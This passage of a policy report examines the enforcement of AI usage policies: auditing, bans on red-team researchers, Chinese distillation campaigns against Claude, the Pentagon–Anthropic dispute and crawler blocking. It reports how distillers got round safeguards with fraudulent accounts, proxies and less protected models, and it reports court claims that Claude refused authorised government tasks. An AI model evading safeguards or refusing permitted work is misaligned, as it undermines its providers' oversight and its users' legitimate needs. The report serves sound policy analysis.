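Stolen accounts also make the number of bans harder to interpret. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing that account would add one to the count, even though the customer who owned the key had done nothing wrong.

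An outside auditor could estimate a violation rate by sampling conversations, including those that no classifier had flagged. Suppose the invented service has a million conversations a month and its classifiers flag 2,000:

| Group | Conversations | Auditor reads | Violations in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 5 | About 500 |

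The estimate is 2,100 violations, or 0.21% of conversations, and the classifiers missed about a quarter of them. The number missed is very uncertain because it is based on just five conversations. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 160 to 1,160, so the auditor would want a larger sample.

Even 0.21% might be misleading, because most conversations offer little temptation to break a rule. If all 2,100 violations came from 20,000 conversations about computer security, the violation rate for that subject would be more than 10%. The auditor should say which conversations count as opportunities and which version of the policy applied.

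This audit would require access that outsiders don't normally have. The auditor would need the conversations, records of warnings and successful appeals, and a way to tell which accounts belong to the same person. Reading thousands of private conversations that nobody has flagged would also intrude on people who did nothing wrong. Klyman suggests asking users to donate their chat logs, which avoids that intrusion, but fraudsters are unlikely to donate theirs.

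The auditor couldn't tell from conversation records alone whether customers kept their promises about what they do outside those conversations. The auditor could visit the websites of randomly chosen business customers to see whether their chatbots identify themselves as AI, but would have to inspect a clinic to check that a qualified person reviews its medical advice.

### Do broad rules deter the wrong people?

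Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to do what the policy forbids. For example, they have to ask a model to help with a scam to find out whether it will. The provider may ban a researcher's account for this testing, called red teaming, because it looks much like an attack.

Critics argue that such bans deter honest researchers more than offenders. A researcher typically works under their own name and may need the account for other projects, while offenders expect to lose accounts and plan for it. The operators of the electricity-price campaign used VPNs to disguise their location and reach a service that OpenAI doesn't offer in China. In 2024, Klyman reported that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately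 against research. The worry was therefore widespread, but the number of signatures doesn't measure how many studies people abandoned because of it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts over that research. The proposal's most important condition was that the company not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

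The three main providers have since kept or added ways to give permission, but their usage policies contain no such general protection. Anthropic forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation. Its programme for security professionals helps people use Claude to test other systems, which is different from testing Claude itself. Google could apply its scientific exception, but it decides when to do so.

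OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, this would cover a journalist who opens an account to see whether ChatGPT gives dieting advice to someone posing as a 14-year-old. The same policy allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its limits on training other models, so it's unclear which evaluations count as forbidden safety testing. A cautious university lawyer would probably tell researchers to ask OpenAI first, which gives the company a say in who examines its product.

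Providers have reason to be wary of people who claim to be testing. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A promise never to ban anyone who says they are a researcher would be easy to abuse, but the 2024 proposal would cover only researchers who follow disclosure rules and act in good faith. An independent body could decide disputed cases, which would protect providers from false claims without letting them choose their own critics.

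## Can contract terms stop rivals from training on a model's outputs?

Contract terms cannot stop rivals by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one, yet Anthropic says Chinese companies' distillation campaigns accounted for about 190 million exchanges with Claude between March and July 2026. The terms give a provider grounds to close an account, but they do little to stop a foreign company that signed up under false names. Providers have therefore added technical defences and asked the US government for help.

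### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer usually does this in four steps:

1. Collect a large number of questions or tasks in the area where the student is weak.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Discard the poor answers.
4. Train the student to produce similar ones.

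A developer that trains on another model's answers pays for each answer once and can reuse it in every later training run. Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

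A teacher model can also improve a student model without supplying answers for it to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade responses so that another model could learn from the grades. Other developers have a teacher invent tasks for the student to practise on.

AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method but objects to competitors doing it secretly and without permission.

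### Why providers rely on contract

AsiaOne notes that distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission.

Copyright offers a provider little help. A chatbot's answers, like a model's weights, probably lack the human authorship that US copyright requires. A student model can also learn from an answer without repeating its wording.

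Contract terms may not bind a developer that gets a model's outputs from someone else. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. Whoever collected and sold the transcripts may have broken Anthropic's terms, but a developer that only buys transcripts may never have accepted those terms. Even if a customer did accept them, a court might decide that copyright law pre-empts a breach-of-contract claim, as one did when X Corp. sued over scraped posts.

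Some of the conduct that providers allege would be unlawful regardless of what the student model learned. Anthropic says that proxy services, which resell access to American models, open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen access keys. Such fraud is probably a firmer basis for legal action than the training, if someone can identify the culprits and bring them to court.

### What providers have reported

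OpenAI complained first. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

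Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other information attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

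The numbers grew after that. Anthropic reported campaigns by seven companies in September and gave totals for five of them. It counted over different periods, so the daily averages in the last column, calculated from its totals, are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
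| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports on a letter to two senators in which Anthropic put the total at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so either Alibaba's use rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

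Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers while believing they were using Kimi. If this is right, their data was sent to an American company without their knowledge.

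Outsiders can't check these accounts against the server logs, which Anthropic holds. The totals don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many developers wanted to distil Claude but obeyed the terms.

### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

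The advisory officially supports the companies' accusations, but some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year and may have used the newer models to do so, but not in the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without an OpenAI account.

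ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". A spokesperson credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

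Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters the Chinese officials made no concrete commitments. Their exception for theft may not mean much if rights in a model's outputs are as weak as they seem.

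### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

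The published evidence doesn't show how much these campaigns improved the companies' models, because a count of exchanges measures only how much material a company collected. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, so a substantial effect is plausible.

许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on Claude's work and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A student that learned from Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, which was 8.6 percentage points higher than the 71.8% scored by one that saw only summaries of the reasoning. Measuring the overall effect of distillation would also require the score of a similar model that had learned nothing from Claude.

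Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts of how much distillation helped. If Chinese models owe their progress mainly to distillation, that progress is no longer evidence that American limits on chip exports have failed. Anthropic, which supports those limits, makes this argument. Chinese developers naturally prefer to credit their engineers. The disclosures make it hard to believe that distillation helped Alibaba only a little, but they don't establish that it mattered more than everything else.

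### From written terms to stronger measures

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Proxy services get around this by opening accounts elsewhere, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning accounts individually therefore achieves little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

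Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. A single request for help analysing data looks innocent, so Anthropic's detection systems check for huge numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. Owners of accounts that show signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, may have to verify their identity. Anthropic also shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers.

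Other defences make the outputs less useful for training. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, and classifiers block attempts to extract the rest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers harvested around 90 to 99% less data. That figure refers mainly to reasoning and includes only the extraction Anthropic can see. The 71.8% score suggests that a student model can still learn a good deal from summaries.

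According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers.

A company blocked by one model's safeguards can also try to distil another model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

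The US government has so far responded mostly with warnings. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* describes a cable in which the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In June, Osmonbekov noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, so Anthropic was asking for protection that existing rules didn't provide.

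The September advisory didn't change those rules. NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies immediately detect suspicious use, share information about it, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If the software flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer would unknowingly pay for a worse answer. In May, Uren (2026) had already doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would frighten Chinese companies.

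### Can these companies object?

AI companies now forbid others to train on their models' outputs, but they trained those models on books, articles and pictures whose owners had not agreed and in many cases had refused. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the company had itself reached a settlement with authors over books it had downloaded.

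AI developers are in an awkward legal position when they object to rivals training on their models' outputs. They argue in court that training on copyrighted books is fair use. If they are right, training on a chatbot's answers, which probably aren't copyrighted, should be easier to defend. Developers also want competitors to respect their terms of service, although many websites had terms against scraping too.

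Some critics add that American companies build on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes borrowing in both directions. The critics' point is weaker here because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use, so an American company that follows the licence has permission.

The best reply separates training on material from how the developer got it, as the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did with training on books and pirating them. A company can consistently accept that anyone may learn from material they obtained lawfully while objecting to obtaining it by fraud. On this view, Anthropic was wrong to download pirated books, and a competitor is wrong to open thousands of accounts under false names.

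That reply justifies action against the campaigns Anthropic describes, but not the whole ban. A start-up that pays for Claude under its own name and openly trains a competing model on the answers has deceived nobody, yet Anthropic's terms still require it to get permission. Providers can say that the start-up accepted those terms and that its product competes directly with theirs, but publishers say much the same about AI companies that scrape their articles and then answer readers' questions.

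Anthropic also makes an argument that doesn't depend on owning the outputs. A student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic reports that distilled models can help with biological or cyber attacks even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. If other researchers confirm this, it would be a reason to restrict distillation of the most capable models, whoever does it, but not to let a provider use a clause that protects its market to stop a competitor who adds good safeguards.

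## What happens when a government rejects a developer's usage limits?

The government can buy from another developer, and it may be able to exclude the first one from far more than the original contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found the label unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a second label issued under a different statute.

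### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

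These two limits rested only on the contract. Anthropic supplied the model, and the department or its contractors ran it. Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The government version, Claude Gov, scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring software couldn't block anything. If officials had used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, the company would probably have found out only from a leak or a public disclosure.

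The department accepted this arrangement for about two years. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From a demand to a deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

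Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

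Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the department and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

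The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

### Two statutes and two courts

The department used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington |
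|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
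| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The different definitions of a risk explain part of the disagreement. One refers to an adversary and the other to a person, and an American supplier fits the second more easily. But the courts also read the same events differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, based on what officials had said and when. They first threatened a designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and in the measures themselves they attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology.

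In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

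The evidence about these incidents is more limited than that summary suggests. The California court describes one set of refusals, which happened in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the record showed that the agency suspected malice. The dispute about the overseas operation began with a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

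The department's lawyers also said that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't have removed the risk, so it's hard to see why refusing to sign created it. The best answer is that the refusal showed how strongly Anthropic felt about these uses. But Anthropic objected openly and offered to help the department switch suppliers, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

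The courts also disagreed about what fair procedure required. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Katsas thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough, because the statute in his case allows a delay when the matter is urgent. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the department's 3 March determination until 19 March.

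Both rulings currently stand, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California order blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's instruction to military contractors to cut all ties, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

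### Who should decide what the model is for?

Anthropic can argue that it was limiting its own product and leaving the military free to act by other means. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to approve a plane for loads it hasn't tested without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic's testing had convinced it that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. Anthropic argued in court that if the department thought the product unsuitable, it could "just not buy it", as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) puts it.

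The company's argument about surveillance mainly concerned gaps in the law. An official may be allowed to read one person's public posts but has no time to read everybody's. A model can read them all and build a profile of each author, a possibility that the people who wrote the existing rules may never have considered. A promise to use Claude only lawfully wouldn't prevent this if no law forbids it.

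The government's case begins with accountability. Congress and the courts set the limits on war and surveillance, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and another company could use the same power to forbid something most voters want, such as missile defence. Contract limits also need interpreting, sometimes during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government.

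This is a strong reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, though it is more persuasive for weapons than for domestic surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens closely enough may weaken the elections and protests that are supposed to hold it accountable. Still, a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a surveillance law, because Congress could write a limit that applied to every supplier and that courts could interpret.

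The accountability argument does much less to justify the designation. The best defence of that step is that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the department, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed it. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers acknowledged that the department could tell contractors not to use Claude, even for writing software, without relying on the California designation.

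### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on the day the department broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and described much of their messaging as lies. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, so the memo is weak evidence about the deal. The California court's account doesn't include OpenAI's contract terms or details of how the safety layer works.

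Anthropic relied on a written ban that it couldn't enforce technically, whereas a safety layer is a technical measure, such as a classifier that blocks some requests. Hegseth's January order limits what a supplier can get in writing. If a contract permits any lawful use, a clause against illegal surveillance prohibits nothing new, though it adds a promise to obey existing law and perhaps another way to enforce it. Any stricter limit would have to be technical.

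The department's original objection would also apply to a technical limit. Katsas upheld Claude's exclusion partly because built-in restrictions might stop it from doing authorised work. A safety layer that blocked a lawful military task would create the same problem, whichever company supplied it. A layer that blocked only unlawful or mistaken requests would be more acceptable to the department and could still be useful, but it wouldn't reproduce Anthropic's two limits.

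Outsiders can check very little of this:

| Protection | What would show that it works | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The full text, plus records of how the department uses the model | The public, for any text the parties publish; the department, for the records |
| Refusals trained into the model | Tests of the exact version that the department runs | The department and its cloud providers |
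| Safety layer | Tests of what it blocks, and proof that nobody has switched it off | Whoever operates the layer, and anyone they let in |

Tests of the public ChatGPT or Claude are a poor guide to the government versions. For example, the commercial Claude can intervene when it detects harmful activity, whereas Claude Gov's monitoring only recorded scores. A company could describe its safeguards accurately and still leave the public unsure which ones apply to military work. An independent inspector with a security clearance could find out, but would have to be free to report violations to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee.

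### What a limit is worth to the weaker party

A provider can enforce its usage policy against an ordinary customer by closing the account. Anthropic's only comparable threat was to stop supplying the department, which matters only if the department can't easily replace Claude. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's announcement within hours supported his claim. Governments can also run open-weight models, whose developers have no service to withdraw.

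Claude wasn't completely replaceable, however. Hegseth had just called Anthropic a security risk, but he wanted its service to continue for up to six more months. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. At about the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun using the model. Anthropic's bargaining power depended partly on having a model that the government wanted and couldn't get elsewhere, an advantage that may last only until a competitor's next release.

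The customer's power to punish mattered more, because it changed how much Anthropic stood to lose:

| Government's response | What the supplier loses | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from another company | The contract, here up to $200 million over two years | Lawful; Lin called the department free to choose its vendor |
| Exclude the supplier from the department's supply chain | Also its sales through contractors on defence work | Upheld in Washington under one statute, struck down in California under another |
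| Bar it from all federal work and from any business with defence contractors | Billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, by Anthropic's estimate | Blocked in California |

A supplier might accept losing one contract to keep a limit it cares about, but few could accept losing every customer that also sells to the military. The D.C. Circuit judges who refused to suspend the designation in April described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description leaves out the effect on the next supplier, which will begin negotiating knowing what it could lose by refusing.

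Some of the damage also goes beyond what the law requires. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor that can switch models easily, dropping them is a sensible precaution even if it expects Anthropic to win.

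By refusing, Anthropic avoided giving written permission for two uses it considered unsafe and brought a private negotiation into public view. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it. But if the department uses another company's model for the same surveillance, the people being watched are no better off. They would be better protected if every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, but the January order makes that less likely by offering the department's business to whichever company will drop the limit.

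## What do technical barriers add, and what do they cost?

Technical barriers stop many bots and users that would ignore a written rule, and they make it harder for the rest to persist. But they can't always distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, and they often block archives, researchers and honest customers. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because the developer has to build any lasting barrier into the model before releasing it.

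### Blocking crawlers at the network

A website owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch a page, or a network block to withhold the page from them. For a block, the website's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands between the server and its visitors, checks each request for signs of an unwanted bot. These may include the user agent, the IP address or small technical details that distinguish a person's browser from an automated program. The server or company may then send the bot an error message, a puzzle meant for humans or fake content.

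Liu and colleagues measured how common this kind of blocking was in October 2024. They compared how the 10,000 most popular websites responded to requests made without an AI crawler's name and requests made under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of these sites, 1,433 (14%) blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those also restricted them by name in robots.txt, so a count based on robots.txt would have missed nearly all of them. The true share was probably higher than 14%, because another 15% of sites blocked the researchers' software whatever name it used.

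Cloudflare had recently introduced a one-click setting for blocking AI bots, but few large sites used it. Of the 1,875 Cloudflare sites that the researchers could classify, 107 (5.7%) had switched it on.

In June 2026, DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular websites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that 65.3% of the sites let all ten in and 2.4% stopped every one. DataDome benefits from making websites look exposed, and some owners may not mind a bot reading their homepage. The test also differs too much from the 2024 study to show whether blocking has become more common.

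A login page turns away every visitor without an account, so the site doesn't have to recognise bots. But human readers have to sign up, and search engines can't index the pages behind the login. Bots also request login pages. On DataDome's customers' sites, AI tools did so more than eight times as often in June 2026 as in January. Some of these tools may have been assistants acting for the sites' real customers, like the one Perplexity built for shopping on Amazon.

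### Publishers switch to allowlists

An allowlist names the bots that are welcome and refuses all others, including ones that don't exist yet. Several large publishers adopted allowlists in 2026, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* and Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. News reports call this blocking, but at Reuters and the Journal it is mainly a stricter request:

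| Publisher | When it switched | How it refuses other bots | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | Start of 2026 | Network block | Over 30,000 user agents blocked, up from about 2,100 |
| Reuters | May 2026 | robots.txt, with some enforcement by its servers | "Hundreds" of bots refused |
| Time | May 2026 | A bot-management service from ScalePost | About 70 bots allowed |
| The Wall Street Journal | May 2026 | robots.txt | More than 60 bots allowed |

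Disallowing all bots by default is still rare. Known Agents examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2% did so.

Reuters knows that bots can ignore its robots.txt file. Alphonse Hardel, who leads its licensing business, told Digiday that Reuters uses the file to tell AI companies to negotiate. Reuters can also compare its logs with its public list of approved bots to look for unauthorised scraping. The Wall Street Journal's list includes three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the Journal's owner, News Corp.

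A network block adds pressure on companies that ignore such messages. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. argues that a block doesn't have to be perfect, because even the scrapers that get through lose time and money. She estimates that blocking all bots by default adds two seconds to each request for most scrapers. That would add about 23 days for a scraper that fetches a million pages one after another. Large scrapers fetch many pages at once, so the delay adds more to their expenses than to their waiting time. The added expense could still matter to a company that makes a small profit on each page it resells.

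Blocking can also save the publisher money. Hardel said the savings from lower bot traffic can almost cover a bot-blocking company's fee. But it's easy to make mistakes with a list this broad. When People Inc. switched, it broke its own email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the email services check links before sending.

### One crawler with two jobs

A network block can refuse a visitor but can't control what an admitted visitor does with a page. Liu and colleagues point out that it therefore can't separate search from AI training when one crawler, such as Googlebot or Apple's Applebot, collects pages for both. A site that wants to stay in search has to admit the crawler and rely on Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, which are only requests.

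OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can block GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot. How useful a block is therefore depends partly on whether the operator separates its crawlers this way. Operators have the least reason to make blocking easy when publishers rely heavily on their search engines.

In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Google said it would offer the controls worldwide. According to Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training* (2026), the order also covers the training of Google's models. It applies to decisions made inside Google, which a website's technical blocks cannot affect.

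### Signed identities

Blocking a crawler by name fails if it gives a false name. Companies can help websites verify a crawler's identity by publishing its IP addresses, but not all do. Anthropic didn't at the time of Liu and colleagues' study, so websites had little besides the stated name to identify its crawler.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a crawler prove who runs it:

1. The operator creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
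2. The crawler uses the private key to add a signature to each request.
3. The website, or a company that protects it, checks the signature with the public key.
4. The website then applies its own rules for that operator.

A scraper can't forge GPTBot's signature without OpenAI's private key. Cloudflare is helping to develop the signing protocol, which it describes as a public, standard way for bot owners to identify themselves.

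A valid signature proves the operator's identity but not how the operator plans to use the page. People's browsers don't sign their requests this way, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is a bot. Websites therefore still need other methods to detect bots disguised as human visitors.

### Paying for each crawl

Payment per crawl lets a website charge crawlers for access rather than block them. When a crawler requests a page without paying, Cloudflare's system returns a price instead of the page. A crawler that accepts the price repeats its request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the website. The owner can charge some crawlers, admit others free and refuse the rest. TollBit sells a similar service.

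Charging AI crawlers works only if publishers can block the ones that don't pay, because a company has little reason to pay for pages it can take for free. Trusted Media Brands, a publisher that uses both services, told Digiday that some bots still get past them. Jacob Salamon, who runs its business development, values the services mainly as leverage in licensing talks. He also expects the published rates to support a legal claim if a court later rules that AI companies should have paid. The rates could help show market harm in a fair use case, but they are weak evidence of a market if nobody has paid them.

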